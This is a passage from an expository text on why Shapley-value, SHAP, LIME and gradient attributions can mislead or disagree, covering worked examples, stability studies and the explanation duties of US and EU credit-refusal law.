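Users often make this step anyway. *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* computed Shapley values for tree-based models that predict complications during operations. The paper's case for completeness is reasonable: it puts the attributions on roughly the same scale as the model's output. But the paper also says that a positive attribution means the feature generally increases the predicted risk. If the model's risk curve for a measurement has a peak, as $g$ does, an attribution can be positive for a patient whose predicted risk would fall if the measurement rose further. An anaesthetist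 deciding whether to raise or lower a measurement needs to know which way the predicted risk moves from the patient's current value.

Under the defence, a complete attribution is the right tool for few uses. It can explain why an applicant scored below the average applicant, or reconcile a change in a portfolio's average score with changes in its columns. But most reasons given for explaining single predictions, such as recourse, treatment and fairness checks, concern what would happen if something changed.

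### Irrelevant columns that outrank relevant ones

A second criticism is that Shapley values can mislead even about which columns a prediction depends on. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared them with logic-based explanations. A set of columns is *sufficient* for a prediction if every possible row with the same values in those columns gets the same prediction. A column is *relevant* if it belongs to a sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any column were removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

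One of their examples has three yes/no columns. If $x_1 = 1$ the model returns $x_2$, and if $x_1 = 0$ it returns $x_3$. For the row (1, 0, 1) the output is 0. The values $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ guarantee this output, and no other minimal set does, so $x_3$ is irrelevant. Its Shapley value is nevertheless 1/8 when all eight possible rows are equally likely:

- With nothing known, the average output is 1/2. Learning that $x_3 = 1$ raises it to 3/4. This step has weight 1/3 and contributes 1/12.
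- If $x_2 = 0$ is already known, learning $x_3$ raises the average from 1/4 to 1/2. This step has weight 1/6 and contributes 1/24.
- If $x_1 = 1$ is known, learning $x_3$ changes nothing.

A relevant column can also have a Shapley value of zero. For the row (1, 1, 1), all three columns are relevant, but the Shapley value of $x_1$ is exactly 0 because a gain in one ordering of the columns cancels a loss in another.

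In these two rows no irrelevant column outranks a relevant one, but a smaller invented example shows how that can happen. A lender charges every existing customer a fee of 1. New customers pay nothing if they have a guarantor and 4 if they don't. If the four kinds of customer are equally common, the average fee is 1.5. An existing customer with a guarantor pays 1, and would pay the same without the guarantor. Revealing that this person is an existing customer lowers the expected fee by 0.5 if it comes first, but raises it by 0.5 if it comes after the guarantor. The Shapley value of existing-customer status is the average of these two changes, which is 0. Revealing the guarantor lowers the expected fee by 1 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The guarantor therefore gets all the credit for this person's below-average fee, even though the fee depends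 only on being an existing customer.

Huang and Marques-Silva searched all Boolean functions of three and four variables and found functions with each of these problems. They describe such functions as not at all uncommon. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant columns above relevant ones in functions with any number of variables. None of these models was a deep network, but a network can reproduce them. The three-column example needs only two ReLUs: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_1)$ has the same output on all eight rows, so it has the same Shapley values. It is unknown how often training on real data leads to such functions.

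Critics also doubted whether the first examples were typical. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges that the examples might have been hand-picked and that they treated class labels as numbers, while many models output probabilities. It presents further proofs meant to address both objections.

The more important objection is that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds that it would be hard to interpret Shapley values in a way that kept these results from misleading a human reader. It also points out that advocates had promised that any feature with no influence on the prediction would receive a contribution of zero.

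That promise is ambiguous, and much of the dispute comes from the ambiguity. Under the axiom behind it, a column gets zero if it never changes the output in any combination with the others. The guarantor does change the fee for new customers, so the axiom doesn't apply and the mathematics is sound. But someone who pays the fee would naturally take "no influence on the prediction" to refer to their own fee, and on that reading the promise is false. The −0.5 means that guarantors lower the fee on average when the type of customer isn't yet known, which few customers would want to know.

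Relevance also has problems on tables. It treats every combination of values as possible, so the model's output for a 22-year-old with 25 years of service can make a column relevant even though no such applicant exists. It doesn't measure how much a column matters. It also concerns only the model, whereas *Explainable AI needs formalization* objects to attributions for columns that are unrelated to the outcome in the data. Suppose one column records the true signal plus noise and another records only the noise. A good model subtracts the second from the first, and SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and the gradient all assign the noise column some importance. By Huang and Marques-Silva's standard that may be right, since the model needs the column to make its prediction.

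In their first paper, they also compared the rankings from the SHAP package with exact Shapley values, using decision trees trained on six data sets with yes/no columns and the same uniform distribution of inputs for both. The rankings agreed completely for only 113 of 3,200 rows, or 3.5%. On one data set they agreed for 50 of 64 rows, and on another for none of 1,024. Ties may explain part of the disagreement, because tiny estimation errors can put columns with equal exact values in either order. Even so, users can't rely on the package to compute the exact order of the columns correctly.

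The critics have since become less hostile to Shapley values themselves. *On Correcting SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) traces the failures to the choice of $v(S)$, the value of knowing a set of columns. SHAP uses an average output. One could instead set $v(S)$ to 1 if the set is sufficient for the prediction and to 0 otherwise. In the fee example, existing custom alone is sufficient and the guarantor alone is not, so the Shapley values become 1 and 0. With this choice, the attributions no longer add up to the difference between the fee and the average fee. *The Explanation Game* (2025) proposes a new definition meant to remove all the reported flaws, but still advises giving up existing SHAP implementations where rigour is essential. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva still cite Shapley values as a prime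 example of a provable lack of rigour in explanation methods.

Such corrected values are hard to compute. Proving that a set of columns is sufficient requires showing that no row with the same values in those columns gets a different prediction. This is quick for a truth table with a few columns. Huang and Marques-Silva note that deciding whether a column is relevant is NP-complete even for some restricted kinds of Boolean circuit, so no efficient general algorithm is known. They expect their own logic-based measure to be hard to compute for complex models. For a deep network with dozens of numerical columns, sampling rows can turn up a counterexample, but finding none does not prove that the set is sufficient.

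## Several explanations for one prediction

Anyone who doubts an attribution can compute another with a different method and compare the two. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use explanation methods in their daily work. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The interviewees came from explainability groups and mailing lists at three US companies in technology and finance, so they may notice such conflicts more than most users.

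The earlier worked example of a credit limit showed that correct methods can produce different attributions for the same applicant. A single method can also produce different attributions if it draws different random samples, someone encodes a column differently, or the lender retrains the model on the same data.

### How much methods disagree

Of the 25 interviewees, 24 said that the numbers cannot be compared between methods, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns shares of the output. They instead compare which columns are in the top five to ten, what order they come in, and whether each one raises or lowers the output. One interviewee had seen an explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal and another in which it counted against the refusal.

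Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Suppose two methods explain the same refusal, with these attributions in order of size:

- Method A: debt +0.30, income −0.20, bankruptcy +0.10, savings −0.05, age +0.02
- Method B: debt +1.1, bankruptcy −0.8, income −0.5, age +0.3, savings −0.1

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three columns that appear in both top threes | 1 |
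| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign and position | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two orders of all five columns | 0.8 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of the ten pairs of columns that come in the same order | 0.8 |

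The researchers applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, the gradient times the input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The model was a network with four hidden layers, and the COMPAS data covered 4,937 defendants in seven columns. They ran KernelSHAP on all 128 subsets of the columns and used enough samples for the other sampling methods' results to stabilize, so sampling noise can explain little of the disagreement.

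For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for some defendants. Feature agreement among the top five columns was somewhat higher than most of the other measures, but chance accounts for much of that. Two sets of five columns out of seven must share at least three, and two random sets share 71% of their columns on average. Rank agreement has a lower chance level, because two random orders of $d$ columns put the same column in a given position with probability $1/d$, which is 14% for the seven columns of COMPAS and 5% for the 20 columns of German Credit.

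Methods disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this may be because German Credit has more columns, and the chance levels support that explanation. The German Credit network is also a poor test case because it may have learned little that an explanation could describe. It classified 70% of the test applicants correctly, about the same as if it had called every applicant a good customer.

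The gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and the gradient times the input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. A linear model with the term $w x$ shows why. The gradient is $w$, and so is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The gradient times the input is $w x$, and so is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. With $w = 2$ and $x = 3$, the first pair gives 2 and the second gives 6. If the average applicant has $x = 5$, the Shapley value is $2(3 - 5) = -4$.

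Krishna and colleagues found that the methods disagreed about as much for the network as for a logistic regression, or more, and suggest that complex models are harder for every method to approximate. That may explain part of the disagreement, but the three numbers in the linear example differ even though a linear model needs no approximation.

### How people choose between them

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, five pairs each of explanations of the COMPAS network. In 68% of the responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers had picked the pairs to cover various levels of agreement, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often methods conflict in practice.

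Participants who saw a disagreement then said which explanation they would rely on, if either, and why. In 33% of the reasons, they cited the general merits of a method, such as its theory or how recent its paper was. In 32%, the reason was that one explanation matched their intuition better, and in 23% it was that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data.

None of these is a good reason to believe an explanation of a particular prediction. Choosing by intuition is the most worrying because it favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. If a model does something strange, an accurate explanation will look wrong. Choosing by convention is no safer, since LIME and SHAP both gave misleading explanations of Slack and colleagues' two-rule classifier on COMPAS.

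The study also asked practitioners about disagreements between explanations in their everyday work, and 14 of the 19 who answered had met them. Seven of those 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm or good documentation, five described no way of resolving the conflict, and two proposed measuring how well each explanation fits the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or were uncertain what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people, not all 25 participants. The sample is small, but the result fits what the interviewees said.

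### The same method with another random seed

A user who settles on SHAP still doesn't get a single answer. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, kept the trained model and the row fixed and ran KernelSHAP five times, each time with 100 different background rows. They tested trees and networks, including the FT-Transformer, a transformer designed for tables. The results for that network were:

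| Data set | Columns | Two runs have different top-three columns | Two runs have different top columns | Five runs don't all have the same top column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | 67.7% |

The third and fourth columns give percentages of all pairs of runs, and the last column gives percentages of people. Give Me Some Credit is a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, of whom 6.7% fell seriously behind on payments. For two thirds of the borrowers tested, the most important reason changed at least once in five runs.

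For one German Credit applicant, to whom the network assigned a 0.94 probability of being a bad risk, the top three columns in one run were credit amount, number of existing credits and loan duration. In another run they were savings, checking account and credit history. Over the five runs, the attribution for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, and its rank from 2nd to 11th. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant, three columns stayed in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

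The size of the problem depends on how close the attributions are to one another. With all sets of columns included, KernelSHAP's attribution is an average over the background rows. Let $g$ be the true gap between two columns' attributions and $s$ the standard deviation of that gap from one background row to another. If the errors are roughly normal, two independent runs with $K$ rows each put the columns in opposite orders with probability

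$$2\,\Phi(z)\,\bigl(1 - \Phi(z)\bigr), \qquad z = \frac{g\sqrt{K}}{s},$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If $z = 1$ at 100 rows, the probability is 27%. At 1,600 rows $z$ is 4 and the probability is below 0.01%. Other pairs of columns have smaller gaps and need more rows still. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the number of rows from 100 to 1,600 reduced changes in the top three from 49% to 19% of comparisons.

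Hwang and colleagues stress that the usual check, the straight-line distance between the two lists of attributions, can miss this instability. By that measure, almost no pair of runs differed by more than their random reference level. A defender of SHAP could fairly reply that the changes in rank are therefore swaps between near-ties, which do no harm when a bank looks at the numbers. But applicants usually receive a short list of reasons, and a swap decides which ones are on it.

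Confident predictions didn't guarantee stable explanations. For several kinds of model on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of confident predictions varied more than those of uncertain ones, perhaps because the attributions were all small and close together.

Choosing the background rows more carefully helps only somewhat. With "compress then explain", a method that selects rows to represent the whole training set, the top column still differed in 32% of comparisons on Give Me Some Credit. Replacing the rows with 100 cluster centres made the runs agree closely with each other, but their explanations differed from one based on the full training set. For a decision tree, 89% of them had different top-three columns from the full-set explanation, compared with 6% for random rows.

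More computation removes the disagreement when the table has few columns. On Diabetes, using every training row as background brought disagreement to almost zero. On German Credit, the top three columns still differed in 9% to 13% of comparisons for the neural networks, because 16 columns form 65,536 subsets and the software used at most 1,024 of them. Computing time is a real obstacle, since explaining 9,000 borrowers once, with 100 background rows, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

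### The same person with age in bins

Data engineers often replace a number with a range, such as an exact age with an age group, for reasons unrelated to explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measures how this affects KernelSHAP and LIME. The model was a random forest that predicts from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel trained it once, then explained its predictions for the same 120 people using either their exact ages or the midpoints of their age bins as input.

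Rerunning either method on the same data gives age a different attribution, so Patel used this difference as a noise floor. The table gives the median change caused by binning, divided by the noise floor.

| Bins | KernelSHAP, equal widths | KernelSHAP, equal numbers of people | LIME, equal widths | LIME, equal numbers of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.4 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
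| 10 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

KernelSHAP's change exceeded its noise in all six conditions, while LIME's did so in only two. LIME's noise was about six times as large as KernelSHAP's, so LIME was not the steadier method despite its lower count. When each attribution is divided by the total, one of LIME's two positive results also falls below the noise floor.

The forest's predictions barely changed. At most 5.8% of people received a different predicted class, and the AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.910 at worst. Yet for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bins, the predicted class stayed the same while KernelSHAP's attribution to age changed by more than the 95th percentile of the noise. A company that checks only accuracy after changing its data pipeline would not notice these changes in attribution.

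Feature rankings, however, hardly changed. The median rank correlation between the explanations with and without binning was at least 0.979, and the median person kept the same top three columns in every condition. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite: the rankings changed a lot and the numbers changed little. One likely reason for the difference is that Patel changed only one column in a model that had other strong columns. Another is that the repeats seem to redraw only KernelSHAP's sets of columns and keep the same 40 background rows. If so, the noise floor omits the variation that Hwang and colleagues measured, and some of KernelSHAP's six positive results might disappear if it were included.

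Patel also proves that, for KernelSHAP, binning age inside the model gives the same explanation as binning it in both the person's row and the background rows, then explaining the original model. The proof holds for any model, including a neural network, because it relies only on the fact that binning a column before or after mixing two rows gives the same result.

Binning can reverse the sign of an attribution, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model's score rises by 0.01 per year of age, the applicant is 40, and the background rows have ages 30, 39 and 45. The average background age is 38, so the Shapley value of age is +0.02. Patel's three equal-width bins replace every age below 41.3 with 29.2, and 45 with 53.5. The applicant's age becomes 29.2 and the background average becomes 37.3, so the attribution is −0.08. The binning involves no randomness and the model's formula is unchanged,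 but age now appears to count against the applicant.

The sizes in Patel's table come from one forest, one column and one data set. A forest's output is constant between its thresholds, so a small shift in age often leaves it unchanged, whereas a network's smooth output would change at least slightly with every shift. Whether the network's attributions would change more than a forest's is an open question.

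### The same data with a retrained model

When Hwang and colleagues retrained their models with a new seed and kept the explainer's settings fixed, the attributions also changed. Retraining generally changed them more than a new set of background rows did on the two small data sets, German Credit and Diabetes, and less on the two with about 45,000 rows.

*The Attribution Impossibility* is a preprint that presents such changes as unavoidable when columns are correlated. It concerns global importance, such as the average size of a column's SHAP values over many rows, and asks for three properties of a ranking of columns:

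- It is *faithful* to a model if it puts column $j$ above column $k$ whenever $j$ has the larger importance in that model.
- It is *stable* if it is one fixed ranking, the same for every trained model.
- It is *complete* if it decides every pair of columns, without ties.

The theorem assumes that training can produce a model $f$ in which $j$ is more important than $k$ and a model $f'$ in which $k$ is more important than $j$. The preprint calls this the Rashomon property. Under that assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one of the two columns ahead of the other, say $j$ ahead of $k$. If the ranking is also stable, it puts $j$ ahead of $k$ for both models, so it is not faithful to $f'$.

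The proof is correct and very short, because the assumption contains most of the conclusion. If two models order two columns differently, one fixed order can't describe both. The main question is when the assumption holds. It clearly holds for interchangeable columns, like the two identical salary columns discussed earlier, whose weights depend on the random start. If nothing in the data or the training procedure distinguishes two columns and ties don't occur, each comes first in half of all training runs, so two runs order them differently half the time. Income and debt-to-income ratio, the preprint's lending example, are correlated but not interchangeable, and one of them may well come first in nearly every run.

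The preprint's argument is about whole models, but it also applies to a single applicant. If two retrained networks rank income and savings differently by importance for the same person, no single ranked list of reasons is faithful to both networks.

Three independent researchers wrote the preprint, which dates from May 2026. They checked its theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The check is good evidence that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't show that the assumptions describe real models. For gradient boosting, the theory predicts that the dominant column of a correlated group gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the others, where $\rho$ is their correlation. At $\rho = 0.9$ the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the simulations gave 1.3 for trees of depth 3 and 1.9 for depth 6. For neural networks, the preprint gives no formula and says that the result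 holds if training makes one column in each group dominant. It also wrongly describes Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist.

The preprint's survey is perhaps more useful than its theorem. It reports unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets.

### Whether one can tell which explanation is better

Users who have several explanations and no known right answer look for a score to pick the best one, but the scores that come with the software help little. KernelSHAP's attributions add up to the output by construction, so the error in the sum was zero to machine precision in every condition of Patel's experiment. LIME reports $R^2$, which measures how well its surrogate fits the sampled rows. The median $R^2$ stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in Patel's main comparison, even in the condition where LIME's attribution to age moved by three times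 its noise. Switching on LIME's default binning raised the median to about 0.62, because the surrogate then explained a different set of inputs.

Agreement between explanations is not a reliable sign that they are correct. In Hwang and colleagues' study, explanations computed with cluster centres agreed with one another but differed from the full calculation. If a user runs four gradient methods and two others, the result of a majority vote mostly reflects how many methods of each family were included. Scores that need no ground truth, such as the one Rawal and colleagues propose, still depend on a definition of what a good explanation should achieve.

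A Shapley explanation can fail because the estimate is inaccurate or because a Shapley value isn't what the user needed. One can measure the first error, since the Shapley value is a definite number once the model, row, encoding and background are fixed. Krishna and colleagues could compute it over all 128 feature sets on COMPAS. For wider tables, one can increase the number of samples until the attributions stop changing. Neither method detects the second error.

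One can test that too by defining a precise question and checking the model's output, as Bilodeau and colleagues advise. The data scientist who got opposite signs for the bankruptcy from two methods could remove it from the record and see whether refusal becomes less likely. If the altered record is realistic, the result settles the practical issue, though not which method is better in general.

### Different questions

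Disagreement between methods is largely defensible because the methods answer different questions. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this well, since the methods that agreed were those that measure nearly the same thing. A gradient and a Shapley value measure different things, so there is little reason to expect them to match.

But the defence doesn't cover changes of seed. Two runs of KernelSHAP on the same model, row and training data estimate the same quantity, so if they give different reasons, at least one is inaccurate. The defence partly holds for binning. Patel's proof shows that KernelSHAP receives a different input and background, so it estimates a different quantity, but nobody chose that quantity deliberately and the bar chart doesn't show that it changed.

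Retraining a network produces a different model, so faithful explanations of the two models should differ. An applicant refused by one network is entitled to an explanation of that network, but someone deciding whether income matters for defaults in general should not rely on either network alone.

The defence also makes the users' choices harder to justify. If each method measures something different, users should choose between them according to what they want to know, but hardly any of the reasons participants gave were of that kind. The defence would also let a lender pick whichever explanation suits it.

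### Intervals and averages

One remedy is to report how uncertain each attribution is. In 2021, Slack and colleagues proposed BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, versions of LIME and KernelSHAP that give each attribution a credible interval, a range that contains the value with a stated probability under a statistical model. A wide interval indicates that the method needs more samples.

Such an interval covers only sampling error. It doesn't account for a poor choice of what to estimate, or for the effects of using another encoding or retraining the model. As the number of samples grows, the interval narrows around whatever value the method converges to. If LIME's kernel width makes a coefficient vanish, the interval will narrow around zero, and for Slack and colleagues' own two-rule classifier, it would narrow around the harmless rule's attributions.

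Hwang and colleagues note that the evaluation of these intervals didn't address disagreement about ranks. Separate intervals can't settle a ranking, because the errors of two columns may move together. Suppose two attributions are 0.08 and 0.05, each with a standard error of 0.02. Their 95% intervals overlap widely. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, however, the standard error of the difference is

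$$\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.02^2 - 2 \times 0.9 \times 0.02^2} \approx 0.009,$$

so the gap of 0.03 is well established. Hwang and colleagues' own recommendation is to run SHAP several times and report each column's range of attributions, range of ranks and how often it reaches the top three. This would have shown at once that the reasons for the German Credit applicant were unreliable. It costs five times as much computation when there are five runs.

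Averaging the runs also makes sense, because they estimate the same quantity. When KernelSHAP uses every set of columns, the average of five runs with 100 background rows each equals the result of one run with all 500 rows. Averaging different methods lacks this justification, because the mean of a slope and a Shapley value does not estimate anything, and it changes if income is recorded in thousands.

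*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends a third kind of average, over models. Its method, DASH, trains $M$ models with different seeds and averages the size of each column's SHAP values across them. For two columns whose average importances differ by $\Delta$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for the difference between models, it gives the required number as

$$M = \left\lceil \frac{2.71\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \right\rceil .$$

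With $\Delta = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 0.03$, this comes to 25 models. Since 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the average still has the columns in the wrong order about 5% of the time. For interchangeable columns, $\Delta$ is zero, so no number of models is enough, and DASH reports a tie.

A tie is the accurate result for such columns, and a bank that wants to know which information generally predicts default should prefer the average to a single model's ranking. But the average is a poor explanation for an applicant refused by one model. DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged and explains the average of 25 models, 24 of which had no part in the decision. If the deployed model relies on savings and the others mostly rely on income, the averaged explanation will put income first and give the applicant the wrong reason.

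## Reasons given to people refused credit

If an explanation gives income as the reason for a refusal when the model relied on savings, the applicant may spend a year fixing the wrong problem, and in the United States the lender may also have broken the law.

### What lenders have to tell applicants

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. It also entitles refused applicants to a written statement of specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons, so a lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

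According to the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even one such as the age of a car, which the applicant may not see as relevant to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to give reasons, and wanted applicants to be able to improve their finances or correct mistakes in their records.

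In May 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator in this field, issued a circular on complex algorithms (Federal Register, 2022). It stated that the same duty applies whatever technology a lender uses, and that a lender may not use an algorithm that is too complex for it to give accurate reasons. The CFPB added in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate models, and that lenders must be able to validate these approximations, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models."

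CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists this circular and a 2023 circular on sample forms for refusal letters among the documents that the bureau withdrew on May 12, 2025. The withdrawal did not change the Act or the regulation, because the circular was a policy statement that imposed no obligations of its own. Lenders must still give applicants accurate reasons, but they no longer have the regulator's explicit warning that a SHAP or LIME explanation needs validation.

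In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

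This suggestion differs from the American rule. A US lender must name the factors that counted against the applicant, and an attribution is at least meant to identify those factors. To answer the European court's question, a lender has to run the model on altered data. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows why attributions from SHAP or Integrated Gradients can't replace this step.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. It was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 for credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but relies on the definition of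 a high-risk system, so it is debatable whether refused applicants can already use it.

### From attributions to reasons

Lenders usually express the reasons in standard phrases called reason codes. They can get from a model's output to these phrases as follows:

1. Choose a baseline, such as the average applicant, and attribute the difference between this applicant's score and the baseline score to the columns.
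2. Keep the columns that pushed the score towards refusal, and rank them by size.
3. Combine related columns.
4. Translate the highest-ranked results into reason codes, and add any reason from outside the model, such as a rule against lending to people with a recorded bankruptcy.

The third step can change the main reason. Suppose payments 30, 60 and 90 days late lower an applicant's score by 4, 3 and 3 points, and a high card balance lowers it by 8. The balance ranks first if the lender treats each column separately, but late payments rank first, with 10 points, if the lender combines the three late-payment columns.

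The regulation does not prescribe a baseline. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) explains that the regulation's commentary allows lenders to compare a refused applicant with the average of all applicants or with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. Lenders may also use other methods that give substantially similar results. They should normally state no more than four reasons, so a column's rank can determine whether the applicant is told about it.

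### One applicant and two baselines

An invented lender uses the score

$$60 - 0.5\,b + 2\,h - 10\,m,$$

where $b$ is the applicant's card balance as a percentage of the credit limit, $h$ is the length of their credit history in years and $m$ is the number of payments they missed last year. The pass mark is 48. An applicant with a balance of 70%, a history of 3 years and one missed payment scores 21, so the lender refuses.

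| Column | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Average just above the pass mark | Points compared with all applicants | Points compared with those just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balance | 70% | 50% | 30% | −10 | −20 |
| Credit history | 3 years | 11 years | 5 years | −16 | −4 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −5 | −5 |
| Score | 21 | 52 | 50 | −31 | −29 |

The main reason for the refusal is a short credit history if the lender compares the applicant with all applicants, but it is the card balance if the lender compares the applicant with those who barely passed, because most of them have short histories too. The commentary permits both comparisons. Because the model is linear, SHAP and Integrated Gradients give the same result once the lender has chosen the baseline, and neither makes any estimation error.

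The applicant needs another 27 points to pass. They could get them by reducing their balance from 70% to 16% of the limit, which might take some months, or by waiting thirteen and a half years for their credit history to lengthen. If they are told that the main reason is "short credit history", they may well conclude that nothing can be done.

The choice of comparison also affects whether the applicant discovers an error. Suppose the credit record lists a missed payment by mistake, and the lender states only two reasons. Missed payments rank second in one comparison and third in the other, so only one of the two possible letters would prompt the applicant to check the record.

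A lender using a deep network faces the same choice of baseline, and the sampling noise and misleading signs discussed earlier can also distort the reasons it gives. An applicant who receives only the reason codes can't detect any of this.

### How explanation tools performed on real credit data

Blattner and Spiess, working at Stanford with FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology, ran the most extensive public test of these tools in lending. They used credit bureau data on about 650,000 Americans who had applied for a credit card in 2011 or 2012, and trained models to predict serious payment problems within 24 months of opening an account.

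Two of the models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, were simple and used 44 columns each. Two others, an XGBoost model and a larger neural network, were complex and used 652 columns each. Even the larger network was small by current standards, with only two hidden layers of 30 units.

The researchers then drew 3,000 applicants for whom XGBoost predicted a default probability above 10%, and treated them as refused. Five technology companies applied their own tools to these applicants, and the researchers also applied four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME. Each tool had to identify the four columns most responsible for each refusal.

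Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so Blattner and Spiess devised two indirect tests. In the first, they found the person most similar to the refused applicant on the four named columns and checked whether the model would approve that person. If the four columns account for the refusal, the model should usually refuse that person too. In the second, they changed the four columns, in the applicant's favour where possible, and checked whether the model now approved the applicant. The table gives averages for the tools of each kind.

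| Columns named by | Complex models: similar person approved (lower is better) | Complex models: approved after changes (higher is better) | Logistic regression: similar person approved | Logistic regression: approved after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ranked by harm to the applicant | 4% | 13% | 9% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 18% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 2% | 27% | 2% |

SHAP did well on the complex models when it ranked the columns by how much they raised the predicted risk. Changing the columns it selected also lowered the risk more than changing the columns most closely correlated with them. This is good evidence that SHAP's selections contain information about refusals, despite the theorem that it can be no better than guessing in the worst case. The columns LIME selected were barely better than random ones for the complex models, though for the logistic regression they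 did better than SHAP's on the second test. Blattner and Spiess suggest this is because LIME relies on a linear approximation.

Part of the gap between SHAP and LIME may come from how the users sorted the results. Two of the three LIME tools ranked columns by the absolute size of the attribution, so a column that helped the applicant could appear as a reason for refusal. A lender could make this mistake with a single line of code. Two SHAP tools also ranked columns this way, and on the complex models their share of approved similar people was roughly 19%, compared with 4% for the other SHAP tools.

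The first test is also fairly easy to pass. A tool that named the same four strong predictors of default for every applicant would probably do well, because the model would refuse most people with similar values. The second test is harder because it changes the applicant's own record. On the complex models, changing the features named by even the best tool led to approval for only 15% of applicants. Some applicants were far from the threshold, and changing any four of the 652 columns has little effect.

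Different tools often gave different reasons. For the complex models, two SHAP tools that ranked columns by harm shared an average of 1.8 of the four columns, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. The study concludes that grouping related columns removes most disagreements between the better tools, but its figures support this only for a very coarse grouping. When the researchers grouped columns by what they described, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, the SHAP tools agreed on 2.3 of four. Agreement reached 3.1 when they grouped columns by type of loan, but telling an applicant only that the problem involves credit cards is not useful.

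In a separate task, companies proposed changes meant to get each applicant approved within a year. The proposals worked poorly for the complex models. For XGBoost, they succeeded for 36% of applicants on average, and the most successful tool reached 98% by suggesting an average of 235 changes per person. For the logistic regression, they succeeded for 80% of applicants with about eight changes, but 27% of these changes were larger than any the researchers had observed over a year. For about a third of applicants, the proposed changes involved none of the columns given as reasons for refusal. A letter that correctly explains a refusal may therefore do little to help the applicant decide what to do next.

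In *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), FinRegLab says it is cautiously optimistic about the tools. That seems justified for finding columns related to a refusal. But the data provider had masked the names of some columns, so the study couldn't test whether lenders would have turned the results into accurate reason codes.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

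Unlike the companies in this study, a bank that has refused someone credit may have a reason to hide something from the applicant. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Bordt and others, argues that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the provider and the recipient have opposed interests.

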